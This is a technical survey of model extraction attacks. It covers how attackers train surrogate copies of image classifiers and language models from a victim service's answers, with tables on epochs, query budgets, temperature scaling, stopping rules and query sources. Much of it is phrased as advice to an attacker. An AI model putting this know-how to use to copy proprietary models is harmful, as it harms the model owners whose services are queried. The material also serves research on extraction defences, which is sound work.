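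They used this finding in an attack on a clothing classifier. After sending 10,000 queries, they trained the surrogate for another 1,000 epochs, which would be 100,000 steps with batches of 100. The surrogate reached 75.2% accuracy when the attacker began with 20 unlabelled pictures of clothes and 54.7% with none. A simpler attack that made its queries with random noise reached only 62.2% and 32.9% in these two cases, also after 1,000 extra epochs. Long training evidently did not make up for less informative queries. Zhang and colleagues did not report accuracy before the extra epochs, so their results don't show how much those epochs contributed.

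They also found that the surrogate's quality depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, always produced a significantly worse surrogate than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Surrogates trained for the same number of steps can therefore differ in quality if they use different optimisers.

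### Changing the training routine instead of its length

Zhu and colleagues noticed that a surrogate trained on full-size images soon matches the victim almost perfectly on the transfer set. The training loss is then close to zero, so further epochs change the surrogate little. Their attack, E3, makes the task harder. For most of the training, it cuts a random piece out of each 32 × 32 image, rescales the piece to 24 × 24 and trains the surrogate to give the victim's answer for the whole image. The piece is different each time, but the attacker queries the victim only once per image, with the original. In the final epochs, the surrogate trains on full-size images.

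The smaller images reduced running time by about 13%. The effect on accuracy depended on the queries, which were either 50,000 in-distribution images or 100,000 images from ImageNet:

| Task | Victim | In-distribution: without / with low-resolution stage | ImageNet: without / with low-resolution stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.11% / 95.48% | 94.23% / 94.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 94.48% / 95.62% | 93.22% / 94.01% |
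| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.95% / 78.37% | 74.94% / 72.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 75.72% / 79.16% | 72.71% / 72.34% |

With in-distribution queries, the low-resolution stage helped in all four cases, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. With ImageNet queries, it made little difference in three cases and hurt by 2.6 points in the fourth, a drop much larger than the spread between runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer full-resolution stage would help, but they do not report testing this.

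E3 also uses temperature scaling, a standard way of making a model's probabilities more even. The usual method divides the model's raw scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. An attacker doesn't see the victim's raw scores, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the probabilities are enough, because the same result follows from raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1:

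pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

If the service returns cat 0.70, dog 0.28 and bird 0.02, a temperature of 2 changes these to about 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. Training then gives more weight to the unlikely classes, which hold much of the information in a soft label. The method can't help with hard labels, and it would probably help less if the service rounded small probabilities to zero.

Higher temperatures made the surrogate learn faster and end up more accurate, but raising the temperature above 10 made little further difference. E3 reached 94.11% on CIFAR-10 with temperature scaling but no low-resolution stage, compared with 91.56% for Zhu and colleagues' run of the *Knockoff Nets* attack. Both used 50,000 in-distribution queries and took almost the same time. If a surrogate has stopped improving, the attacker may therefore gain more from a better training routine than from more epochs of the old one.

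### Why patient teachers are expensive

The best evidence for very long training comes from distillation, in which the owner of a large model (the teacher) trains a smaller one (the student) on its answers. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, trained a ResNet-50 student on the soft labels of a much larger network with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared three ways of using the teacher:

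- **Fixed teacher:** the teacher answers once for each image, and the student trains on that answer while seeing altered versions of the image.
- **Consistent teacher:** the program crops the image differently in every epoch and shows the same crop to both models, so the teacher gives a new answer each time.
- **Function matching:** the program also blends pairs of images, and the teacher answers for every blend.

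The students' accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

| Epochs | Fixed teacher | Consistent teacher | Function matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73.75% | 74.95% | 73.89% |
| 90 | 76.45% | 78.05% | 78.00% |
| 300 | 77.76% | 80.08% | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 78.11% | 81.15% | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 77.56% | 81.58% | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | 76.95% | 81.76% | 82.31% |

With a fixed teacher, final accuracy was highest at 1,200 epochs and fell with longer training, although Beyer and colleagues say overfitting began at about 600. When the teacher gave new answers in every epoch, accuracy was still rising at 9,600 epochs.

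The owner of the teacher can ask for new answers freely, but to a black-box attacker every altered image is a new input and costs a query. A fixed teacher needs one query per image, however long the training lasts. A consistent teacher needs one per image per epoch:

queries = images × epochs

Beyer and colleagues trained on about 1.26 million images, so the 9,600-epoch run would need about 12 billion queries. At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries mentioned earlier, that would cost about $6 million. An attacker with 50,000 queries could relabel only 500 images in each of 100 epochs, and would probably do better to send 50,000 different images once each.

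For most attackers, then, the fixed-teacher results are the relevant ones. They show a gain of 4.4 points between 30 and 1,200 epochs, and a loss after that. The results for the other two methods apply when queries are free and unlimited, as they may be when the victim runs on the attacker's own device.

*Knowledge distillation* also shows that epoch counts can be misleading. On a collection of 1,020 flower photographs, a student trained with function matching reached 77.51% accuracy after 1,000 epochs, 92.83% after 10,000 and 96.93% after a million. With batches of 512, a million epochs is about two million steps, fewer than the nearly three million steps in the 9,600 epochs on ImageNet with batches of 4,096.

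Training length can change which method looks best. After 30 epochs on ImageNet, function matching was about a point behind the consistent teacher, but from 300 epochs on it was ahead. Comparing extraction attacks after short training could similarly favour the wrong one.

The surrogate may also need longer training when the query images are far from the task. When Beyer and colleagues distilled a pet-breed classifier using pictures of food, the student reached only about 30% accuracy. With ImageNet pictures, which include many pets, it did almost as well as with pet photographs but could need especially long training.

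Long training on a teacher's answers doesn't always beat ordinary training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that its results contradict those of Beyer and colleagues. With a large number of tokens (words or pieces of words), a student with the best choice of teacher did no better than a model trained on the same amount of text without a teacher, and students with other teachers did worse. Part of the advantage in the ImageNet experiments probably came from the supply of new answers, since the models trained without a teacher had to reuse the same labels in every epoch.

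### Overfitting to hard and soft labels

Hard labels make overfitting more likely because training never reaches a point where the surrogate has matched the answer. Let zₖ be the surrogate's raw score for class k, before the scores become probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy H with respect to this score is

∂H/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

where q is the surrogate's probability and p the victim's answer, as before. Suppose the victim's soft label is cat 0.70, dog 0.28, bird 0.02, and the surrogate already gives exactly these probabilities. All three gradients are then zero, and this image has nothing more to teach. If the victim returns only the hard label "cat", p is 1 for cat and 0 for the others, and the gradients are −0.30, 0.28 and 0.02. Training keeps raising the score for cat and lowering the others until the surrogate is certain, although the victim was not.

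If the victim's hard label is wrong, the surrogate learns to predict the wrong label with high confidence. Memorising one mislabelled photograph doesn't necessarily help an attacker who wants fidelity to reproduce the victim's other mistakes, because the surrogate may have learned a detail that appears only in that photograph.

Beyer and colleagues' results fit this account. They also trained the ResNet-50 on ImageNet's hard labels, without a teacher. With SGD, accuracy was 76.59% after 90 epochs, the shortest run, and fell to 73.48% after 4,800. With soft labels from a fixed teacher, accuracy rose until 1,200 epochs and was only half a point below that peak after 4,800. The comparison is imperfect because the hard labels came from people, not from a victim, and the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

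Blending pairs of images delayed overfitting even with hard labels. With Adam and blended images, accuracy was 78.15% after 1,200 epochs, about the same as the fixed teacher's best result. The label of each blend was the weighted average of the two original labels. An attacker can average the victim's answers in the same way without extra queries, whereas function matching requires a query to the teacher for every blend.

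Soft labels don't fully prevent overfitting. The surrogate may match the victim on every image in the transfer set and still behave differently on images in between, as seems to have happened with the fixed teacher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows little about the victim's data should overfit to the soft labels. Their experiments support very long training on small images of clothes, but the ImageNet results suggest the advice has a limit.

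### Pre-trained starting weights

A surrogate that starts from pre-trained weights already has useful features, so it needs fewer steps to learn the task. In the distillation experiments, a student with pre-trained weights reached 77.52% on ImageNet after 30 epochs, compared with 74.95% for a student that started from random weights and learned from a consistent teacher. By 1,200 epochs the two were nearly equal, at 81.11% and 81.15%, and by 4,800 the randomly initialized student was slightly ahead.

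An attacker who trains for longer may still need pre-training. The student that caught up received new answers throughout training, equivalent to about 1.5 billion queries after 1,200 epochs. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the attacker had only 10,000 answers, and the surrogate did far worse without pre-trained weights, even though the group favoured long training.

The flower photographs are another example. A pre-trained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the 1,020 labelled images without a teacher, reached 97.50%. This was slightly better than the student's result after a million epochs of function matching, which would have required about a billion queries from a black-box attacker. On the other three small collections, the student eventually outperformed the fine-tuned model by 2 to 3 points.

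### Repeating a small set of text

Language model researchers long favoured new data over repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when developers run out of text for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, a few passes over the same text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but the value of further passes fell sharply.

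Their own experiments suggest the opposite for a later stage, when a pre-trained model learns from worked solutions. These solutions, called reasoning traces, can be thousands of tokens long, and developers often collect them from a stronger model. An attacker who trains a surrogate on a commercial model's reasoning traces would be doing much the same thing.

Kopiczko and colleagues varied the number of traces from 200 to 51,200 and the number of epochs from 1 to 256. They used a batch size of one, so the number of steps was simply traces × epochs, and every combination had its own run and learning-rate schedule. They tested the models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. The average accuracies with 51,200 steps were:

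| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo3-7B, training on 400 traces for 128 epochs gave more than twice the accuracy of training on 51,200 traces for one epoch. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single-epoch run, so the comparison didn't give repetition an unfair advantage. But Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three models, did best at 8 epochs and had lost more than half of its peak accuracy by 128. The decline could come from too much repetition or from too few different traces, because the runs with more epochs also used fewer different traces.

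Another experiment helps to separate them. The researchers trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions that they had collected from a version of Qwen3-8B, at two totals of 6,400 and 25,600 steps. Their results show what happens when an attacker quadruples either the epochs or the traces:

| Starting point | Accuracy | Four times the epochs | Four times the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 traces, 1 epoch | 10.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
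| 3,200 traces, 2 epochs | 17.3% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| 1,600 traces, 4 epochs | 22.1% | 35.5% | 24.1% |
| 800 traces, 8 epochs | 25.4% | 30.1% | 33.3% |

Repeating the existing traces and adding new ones lead to the same number of steps. Up to 4 epochs, repetition helped far more than new traces and required no new queries. At 8 epochs, new traces helped more. An attacker in this position would benefit from training on the available answers for about 10 epochs before buying more, though the turning point will differ between models.

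The benefit of new traces also depended on the teacher. With a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 54.0% at 6,400 steps to 49.5% at 25,600. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, it rose from 55.0% to 66.6%.

It is not clear why repetition works so well here. Part of the gain comes from the models learning to finish their answers. They finished only 24% of attempts after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32, and an unfinished solution earns no marks. Kopiczko and colleagues also suggest that the traces bring out abilities the model already had from pre-training, which fits their finding that traces ending in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. If this explanation is right, the results may not apply to a surrogate that has to learn the task from the victim's answers alone.

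Training for more epochs improved the models' accuracy but not their fidelity. They solved more problems but became worse at predicting the teacher's other traces. Some of that decline may reflect overconfidence, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily. But an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's behaviour token by token might have to stop training much earlier than one who wants a good problem solver.

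### Choosing when to stop

The standard method is to set aside some of the data for validation, check the surrogate on it during training and keep the version that scores best. This has two drawbacks in extraction. The attacker can't train on the images set aside, and needs the victim's answers on them to measure fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues used 5,000 validation images in every attack. If the queries for those images are counted too, an attack with a budget of 1,000 queries uses 6,000.

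A smaller validation set uses fewer queries but may be too noisy. If true fidelity is F, the standard error of a measurement on n images is √(F(1 − F)/n). At 80% fidelity, this is 4 percentage points for 100 images and 0.6 for 5,000. An attacker who sets aside 100 of 1,000 queries therefore can't reliably detect an improvement of a point or two.

The more serious problem, which came up earlier with generated images, is that validation images come from the attacker's own source, which may be easier or harder than the victim's real task. Oliynyk and colleagues compared the two for their ResNet-18 surrogates. With original images, validation and test scores were very similar. With the other sources, the surrogates' accuracies at the smallest and largest budgets were:

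| Source | Victim | Validation: 1,000 / 45,000 queries | Test: 1,000 / 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | SimpleNet | 93.18% / 93.34% | 66.20% / 78.88% |
| Generated images | ResNet-34, from scratch | 94.58% / 95.08% | 66.06% / 77.10% |
| Generated images | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 95.94% / 97.74% | 66.83% / 73.81% |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 61.22% / 67.24% | 68.60% / 87.59% |
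| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, from scratch | 64.30% / 71.02% | 71.32% / 89.43% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pre-trained | 67.16% / 77.50% | 73.20% / 91.44% |

An attacker with generated images would think the copy was nearly perfect when it was wrong on a fifth to a third of real photographs. An attacker with CINIC-10 images would underestimate the copy by 6 to 20 points. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute both errors to the difficulty of the images, since the generated ones are simpler than those in CIFAR-10 and the CINIC-10 ones are more complex.

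The attacker can use validation accuracy to decide when to stop as long as it rises and falls with test accuracy, even if the two values differ. With generated images and the SimpleNet victim, validation accuracy rose by only 0.16 points while test accuracy rose by nearly 13, so an attacker who watched only validation accuracy would have seen no reason to continue. These figures compare budgets rather than epochs, but a validation set that barely registers such a large difference between surrogates is unlikely to show which epoch is best.

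Validation fidelity was a better guide than validation accuracy. With CINIC-10, validation and test fidelity rose at every step from 1,000 to 45,000 queries for all three victims, whereas validation accuracy sometimes dipped. With generated images, validation fidelity rose for two victims, but by only about 2 points when test fidelity rose by 11 to 13. An attacker who has to query with generated images should therefore use real photographs to decide when to stop training, even if they can find only a few.

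Another option is to watch how well the surrogate fits the transfer set, which requires no further queries. Kopiczko and colleagues measured the share of tokens in the training traces that the model predicted correctly, and they recommend it as a signal for when to stop adding epochs. For Olmo3-7B this share reached 98.0% at 16 epochs, and accuracy on the test problems hardly changed after that. For Qwen3-4B, though, accuracy was highest when the share was 96.1% and had fallen by 3 points when it reached 99.9%. Stopping as the model approaches full memorisation is therefore safer than waiting for it. None of the work cited here tests this signal on image surrogates, and Zhang and colleagues' experience suggests that with soft labels, relying on it could end training too soon.

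Evaluators usually have the real test set and may be tempted to use it to choose the epoch. Zhang and colleagues report the best test accuracy they observed during training. Suppose a surrogate has stopped improving and its measured accuracy varies randomly between epochs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 100 independent measurements would then be about 1.25 points above the average. Scores from neighbouring epochs are not independent, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows with the length of the run and makes long training look better than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the epoch on one set of images and scoring the surrogate once on another.

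## Copying language models

Most of the victim models so far were image classifiers, which return one label per query. A language model's answers are text, so the surrogate can learn much more from each one. The surrogate also starts out more capable, and a good copy is harder to define.

Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the victim's answer. The usual training loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

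where q is the surrogate's probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of 300 tokens therefore adds 300 terms to the loss. Each token is still a hard label if the service returns only text. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the whole answer could carry up to 5,100. The true figure is far lower, since most tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them.

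The attacker can start from a free model that already follows instructions and solves many of the victim's tasks, so the victim's answers may account for little of the surrogate's final score.

With text, a surrogate's accuracy and its fidelity to the victim can differ even where the victim is right. The surrogate may reach the same correct solution in completely different words, or match the victim's tone and format but get the answer wrong.

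### From text classifiers to chatbots

Early attacks on language models still dealt with single labels. In *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2020), Krishna and colleagues copied models built on BERT, an early language model, by querying them with strings of random words or with sentences drawn at random from Wikipedia.

Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, found that the random words worked badly in their own tests. Random sentences often produced lopsided answers, with one label outnumbering the other by as much as 30 to 1 for a hate-speech detector. Their attack has two steps:

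1. A second language model judges whether each Wikipedia sentence fits a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review." The attacker keeps only those it rates at least 95% likely to fit.
2. The attacker groups the remaining sentences into as many clusters as there are queries to send, and sends the sentence nearest the centre of each cluster.

With 191 hard-label queries to the hate-speech detector, MeaeQ gave 75.8% fidelity, compared with 45.2% for random sentences. Its advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. With 574 queries, choosing the sentences about which the surrogate was most uncertain gave 78.7%, close to MeaeQ's 81.0%. For a classifier of news topics, MeaeQ was only three points better than random sentences at 960 queries. Dai and colleagues suggest that it helps less with news because many Wikipedia articles already resemble news.

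When chatbots appeared, attackers began to copy whole answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that open models trained on a commercial model's answers picked up its style and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing these shortcomings. The open models of the time were far weaker than ChatGPT, and the paper attributes most of that gap to the underlying models. It also argues that a company whose base model is already as good as a rival's could easily imitate the rival's style.

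### Six attacks with 1,000 queries

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks on the same pair of models. The victim, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has 70 billion parameters, and the surrogate, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 8 billion. The attacker saw only the victim's text, up to 1,536 tokens per answer. Meta developed both models and trained them to follow instructions, so the surrogate probably resembled the victim from the start.

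The researchers built a pool of 100,000 prompts from twelve datasets. Real users' messages to chatbots make up 80% of it, and the rest comes from eleven sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and common sense. The attacks differ in how they use the pool and the answers:

- **Direct imitation (SeqKD)** trains the surrogate on the victim's answers to prompts from the pool.
- **Model Leeching** puts prompts from the pool into templates, then trains only on the answer it extracts from the victim's text.
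- **QEDKS** starts from three seed questions and generates the other 997 from templates and as follow-ups to the victim's answers.
- **SODA** takes the direct-imitation surrogate and trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own.
- **LoRD** samples pairs of answers from the surrogate and uses the victim's answer to decide which to reinforce.
- **GAD** trains the surrogate against a second network, which learns to distinguish its answers from the victim's.

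The accuracy score is the average over six public tests, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For fidelity, the researchers gave both models 3,000 further prompts from the pool and compared their answers with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. They also measured repetition, the share of four-token sequences in an answer that duplicate others in it. With 1,000 queries, the results were:

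| Attack | Average accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 61.10% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | 61.12% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

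More accurate copies did not always have higher fidelity. Model Leeching was almost as accurate as the best attack but had the lowest fidelity, probably because it discards most of the victim's wording. QEDKS had the highest fidelity but was two points less accurate.

Of the more elaborate training methods, SODA matched direct imitation, and LoRD and GAD did worse on average. GAD had the best GSM8K score but by far the worst MMLU score. The MMLU score depends on the probabilities that the surrogate gives to the listed options, whereas GSM8K requires it to write out a solution. GAD may therefore have distorted those probabilities without removing much knowledge.

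The differences between the top three attacks are too small to interpret. The average has a standard error of about half a point from the number of test questions alone. Variation between training runs may be larger, but the table has no error bars for it. For a later experiment, Liu and colleagues list another direct-imitation baseline with the same pair of models and the same number of queries. It had 58.29% accuracy and 0.374 fidelity, though other settings may have differed.

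### The missing baseline

The paper doesn't give the victim's accuracy on these tests, or the surrogate's before training, so an accuracy of 61% could mean that the attack succeeded or that the model the attacker downloaded was already that accurate.

One of the paper's other experiments does include an untrained surrogate. There the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogates started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training. The researchers measured how often various models chose the same answer as the victim on 508 multiple-choice questions:

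| Model | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 27.8% |
| Direct imitation, 1,000 queries | 25.2% |
| SODA, 1,000 queries | 25.4% |
| QEDKS, 1,000 queries | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no queries | 70.5% |

Direct imitation and SODA brought the surrogate no closer to the victim. QEDKS added 19 points, although the base model may mainly have learned how to answer questions. The instruction-trained version of the same small model, which an attacker could have downloaded without sending a query, would have matched the victim far more often than any of the three surrogates did. Liu and colleagues included the untrained models to test a method for recognising stolen copies, and didn't use them to measure what extraction had gained.

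### From 100 to 10,000 queries

They tested four of the attacks at three budgets on the Llama models. Each smaller set of pool prompts was part of the next larger one, so the mix of sources stayed about the same. The cells give accuracy, fidelity and repetition:

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 60.70% / 0.343 / 0.121 | 61.10% / 0.337 / 0.124 | 60.54% / 0.139 / 0.464 |
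| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 / 0.122 | 61.12% / 0.338 / 0.122 | 61.44% / 0.159 / 0.406 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 / 0.122 | 61.05% / 0.073 / 0.055 | 56.30% / −0.009 / 0.048 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 / 0.123 | 59.10% / 0.349 / 0.119 | 57.69% / 0.350 / 0.123 |

Accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of queries. It barely changed for direct imitation, rose by 0.6 points for SODA and fell for the other two attacks. Fidelity did not improve for any attack. For direct imitation and SODA, it fell by more than half at 10,000 queries, and their output became far more repetitive.

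The number of epochs stayed fixed as the query budget grew, so larger budgets also meant more training steps. Direct imitation used one epoch with 32 answers per step, or about 3 steps at the smallest budget, 31 at the middle one and 313 at the largest. Model Leeching and QEDKS used two epochs with 16 answers per step, or about 13, 125 and 1,250 steps. These counts assume a single graphics processor, and using more would reduce them. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of more queries with that of longer training, the problem described in the previous section.

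The results at 100 queries give an indirect estimate of the missing baseline, the untrained surrogate's scores. At that budget, all four surrogates had fidelities within 0.013 of one another and repetition within 0.002, even though the attacks used different queries and training methods. The simplest explanation is that so few training steps hardly changed the model they all started from. If so, the untrained surrogate would score about 60% to 61% on accuracy and 0.34 on fidelity, and none of these attacks noticeably improved on it at any budget.

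The collapse in quality at 10,000 queries is harder to explain. SODA starts from the direct-imitation surrogate, so it probably inherited the problem. Overfitting to repeated answers is unlikely, because direct imitation trained on each answer only once. Longer training can't fully explain the collapse, since QEDKS took four times as many steps at ten times the learning rate and its answers did not become more repetitive. The surrogates may have stopped ending their answers properly and run into loops. The researchers give no answer lengths, which would help to test this.

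The experiments don't show whether a better training routine would have produced a better copy from the extra queries. An attacker would probably notice that a surrogate repeated itself and change the routine.

### Larger gains in permitted distillation

Developers of open models often allow others to train on their models' answers, and researchers who do so can run far more queries and tests than most attack papers report. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments on what to ask a teacher model. The teacher was usually DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the student in most experiments was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A black-box attacker would need one query for each of the teacher's answers.

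They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the surrogate in the benchmark above, on 100,000 examples. Its accuracy rose from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 13.1% to 44.4% on a test of programming problems. The gains show that the model can learn a lot from another model's answers. But this experiment used harder tests, a different teacher, answers with full reasoning, and ten times as many answers as the largest budget in the benchmark, so it doesn't show which difference mattered most.

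The training schedule also differed. Guha and colleagues trained for 13 epochs in batches of 32 when they had fewer than 1,000 examples, 7 epochs in batches of 96 for up to 3,160 examples, and 5 epochs in larger batches beyond that. They used smaller batches for small datasets because large ones would have left too few training steps. With 316 examples, this schedule gives about 128 steps, compared with 3 for direct imitation of 100 answers in the benchmark.

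These gains in mathematics and coding limit how far the conclusion of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which studied the models and imitation data of 2023, applies. A stronger student that learns from written-out reasoning can improve at problem solving, though some of the improvement may come from abilities it already had.

### Few question sources or many

Guha and colleagues tested mixtures of sources at a fixed total of 31,600 examples, which is close to the clean test described earlier. For each of three skills (code, mathematics and science), they first trained a separate student on every candidate source. They then ranked the sources and drew equal shares from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The student, the total number of examples and the training settings stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on the skill in question:

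| Number of sources | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 60.1% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 55.9% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| 8 | 21.8% | 54.8% | 41.4% |
| 16 | 20.8% | 50.3% | 40.3% |

Using 16 sources was worse than using one or two for every skill. No mixture beat the best single source for any skill by more than the noise. Two sources did better than the top-ranked source alone for code and science, but the second-ranked source alone did just as well as the two together, scoring 27.5% for code and 45.3% for science in the first round of tests.

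There is still some evidence in favour of mixing query sources for code. Averaged over the tests of all three skills, a mix of two code sources scored 41.3%, while the best single code source scored 38.8% in the first round and 39.9% in the second.

The decline has two possible causes. Each added source ranks lower than those before it, and mixing may itself do harm. To separate them, we can compare each mixture with the average score of its sources when the researchers used each one alone. This calculation assumes that they ranked the sources by average score over all the tests:

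| Number of sources | Code: mixture / average of its sources | Mathematics: mixture / average of its sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.3% / 26.4% | 55.9% / 58.7% |
| 4 | 24.2% / 24.4% | 56.0% / 57.4% |
| 8 | 21.8% / 21.0% | 54.8% / 56.6% |
| 16 | 20.8% / 17.8% | 50.3% / 54.4% |

For code, the mixtures scored at least as high as the average of their sources, so the decline comes from including weaker sources. For mathematics, every mixture scored below the average of its sources, so mixing itself seems to have hurt. Most of the gaps are only slightly larger than the noise. When the researchers trained on the top-ranked source in both rounds, its scores differed by 2.2 points for code and 1.3 for mathematics.

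The quality of the questions mattered more than their variety. Keeping only the mathematics questions to which a small language model wrote the longest answers gave an accuracy of 66.0% in mathematics, compared with 56.6% for random questions from the same source. For code, keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest raised the average over all the tests from 39.7% to 43.0%, although the code score fell slightly.

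### One skill or all of them

A narrow set of queries has a cost that a test of one skill does not reveal. The next table shows how students trained for each skill did on the other two, using the best number of sources for each. The untrained scores are averages calculated from the results for individual tests:

| Training questions | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 17.3% | 46.3% | 29.3% |
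| Code, two sources | 27.3% | 54.7% | 42.1% |
| Mathematics, one source | 12.1% | 60.1% | 41.9% |
| Science, two sources | 9.5% | 50.3% | 44.8% |

The student improved most at each skill when it was trained on questions about that skill. Code questions also raised its mathematics score by eight points, but mathematics and science questions left it worse at code than before training. That loss doesn't matter to an attacker who wants only a mathematics solver, but one who wants a general copy would have to include code questions.

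Whether a pool of prompts is in-distribution therefore depends on what the attacker wants to copy. A general assistant's task inputs are broad, and a pool of users' messages may match them well. For a mathematics solver, most of the same pool is filler, and according to the theory of mixing described earlier, it is better to drop the filler when good questions are plentiful.

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. They argue that copying general behaviour requires queries from many domains, and usually far more of them, whereas an attacker who wants one valuable skill can concentrate the queries on it. Suppose ten skills had nothing in common and each took 10,000 queries to copy. Copying all ten would take 100,000 queries, and an attacker with 10,000 could use only 1,000 on each. Real skills overlap, so the difference should be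 smaller.

The pool in the Llama benchmark is better suited to a general copy. Five of the benchmark's six accuracy tests have related questions in the pool, but these make up only 8.75% of the pool. With 1,000 queries, direct imitation would include about 20 school mathematics problems from GSM8K's training set. This may partly explain why accuracy changed so little. Liu and colleagues never varied the shares, so their results are not evidence for or against mixing.

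The final OpenThoughts dataset covers three skills and uses only one or two sources for each. It has 850,000 mathematics examples from one source, 250,000 code examples from two and 100,000 science examples from two. The student trained on it averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, up from 24.0% before training. The researchers took the proportions of mathematics, code and science from an earlier dataset of theirs that had worked well, and did not compare them with others. The evidence for these proportions is therefore weaker than the evidence for using few sources within each skill.

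### Several answers to the same question

A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, so an attacker who runs short of good questions can ask them again. Guha and colleagues tested this with a fixed total of 31,600 answers. The table gives average accuracy over the tests of all three skills. The researchers removed exact duplicates among the questions for mathematics and science but not for code:

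| Training questions | 1 answer each (31,600 questions) | 4 answers each (7,900) | 16 answers each (1,975) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 39.8% | 41.2% | 41.3% |
| Mathematics | 41.7% | 39.2% | 40.1% |
| Science | 35.0% | 35.8% | 36.2% |

Asking each question 16 times raised scores by one to two points in code and science and lowered them by one to two points in mathematics. An attacker who has 2,000 good questions and can make 32,000 queries could therefore do nearly as well as one who has 32,000 good questions.

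The method works only if the answers vary. In the Llama benchmark, the victim always chose its most likely next token, so asking again would normally have produced the same text. When the service samples its answers, repeated queries reveal something about the probabilities it doesn't return. If half of the solutions begin with a diagram and half with an equation, the surrogate can learn that both openings are common, which it could not learn from one answer.

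### When a better victim makes a worse teacher

The image experiments suggested that more accurate victims are easier to copy faithfully. Studies of language models suggest the opposite, at least when the surrogate is much weaker than the victim. *Distillation Scaling Laws* covers teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Its students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which a text-only service does not provide.

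As the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse. The researchers call this the capacity gap. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

In every case, this distance was larger for better teachers. A student can therefore get better at predicting real text while becoming a less faithful copy of its teacher. The study found that the teacher's size and the amount of data it was trained on affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text. It attributes the gap to the student's limited ability to represent and learn what the teacher has learned, which depends only partly on the student's size.

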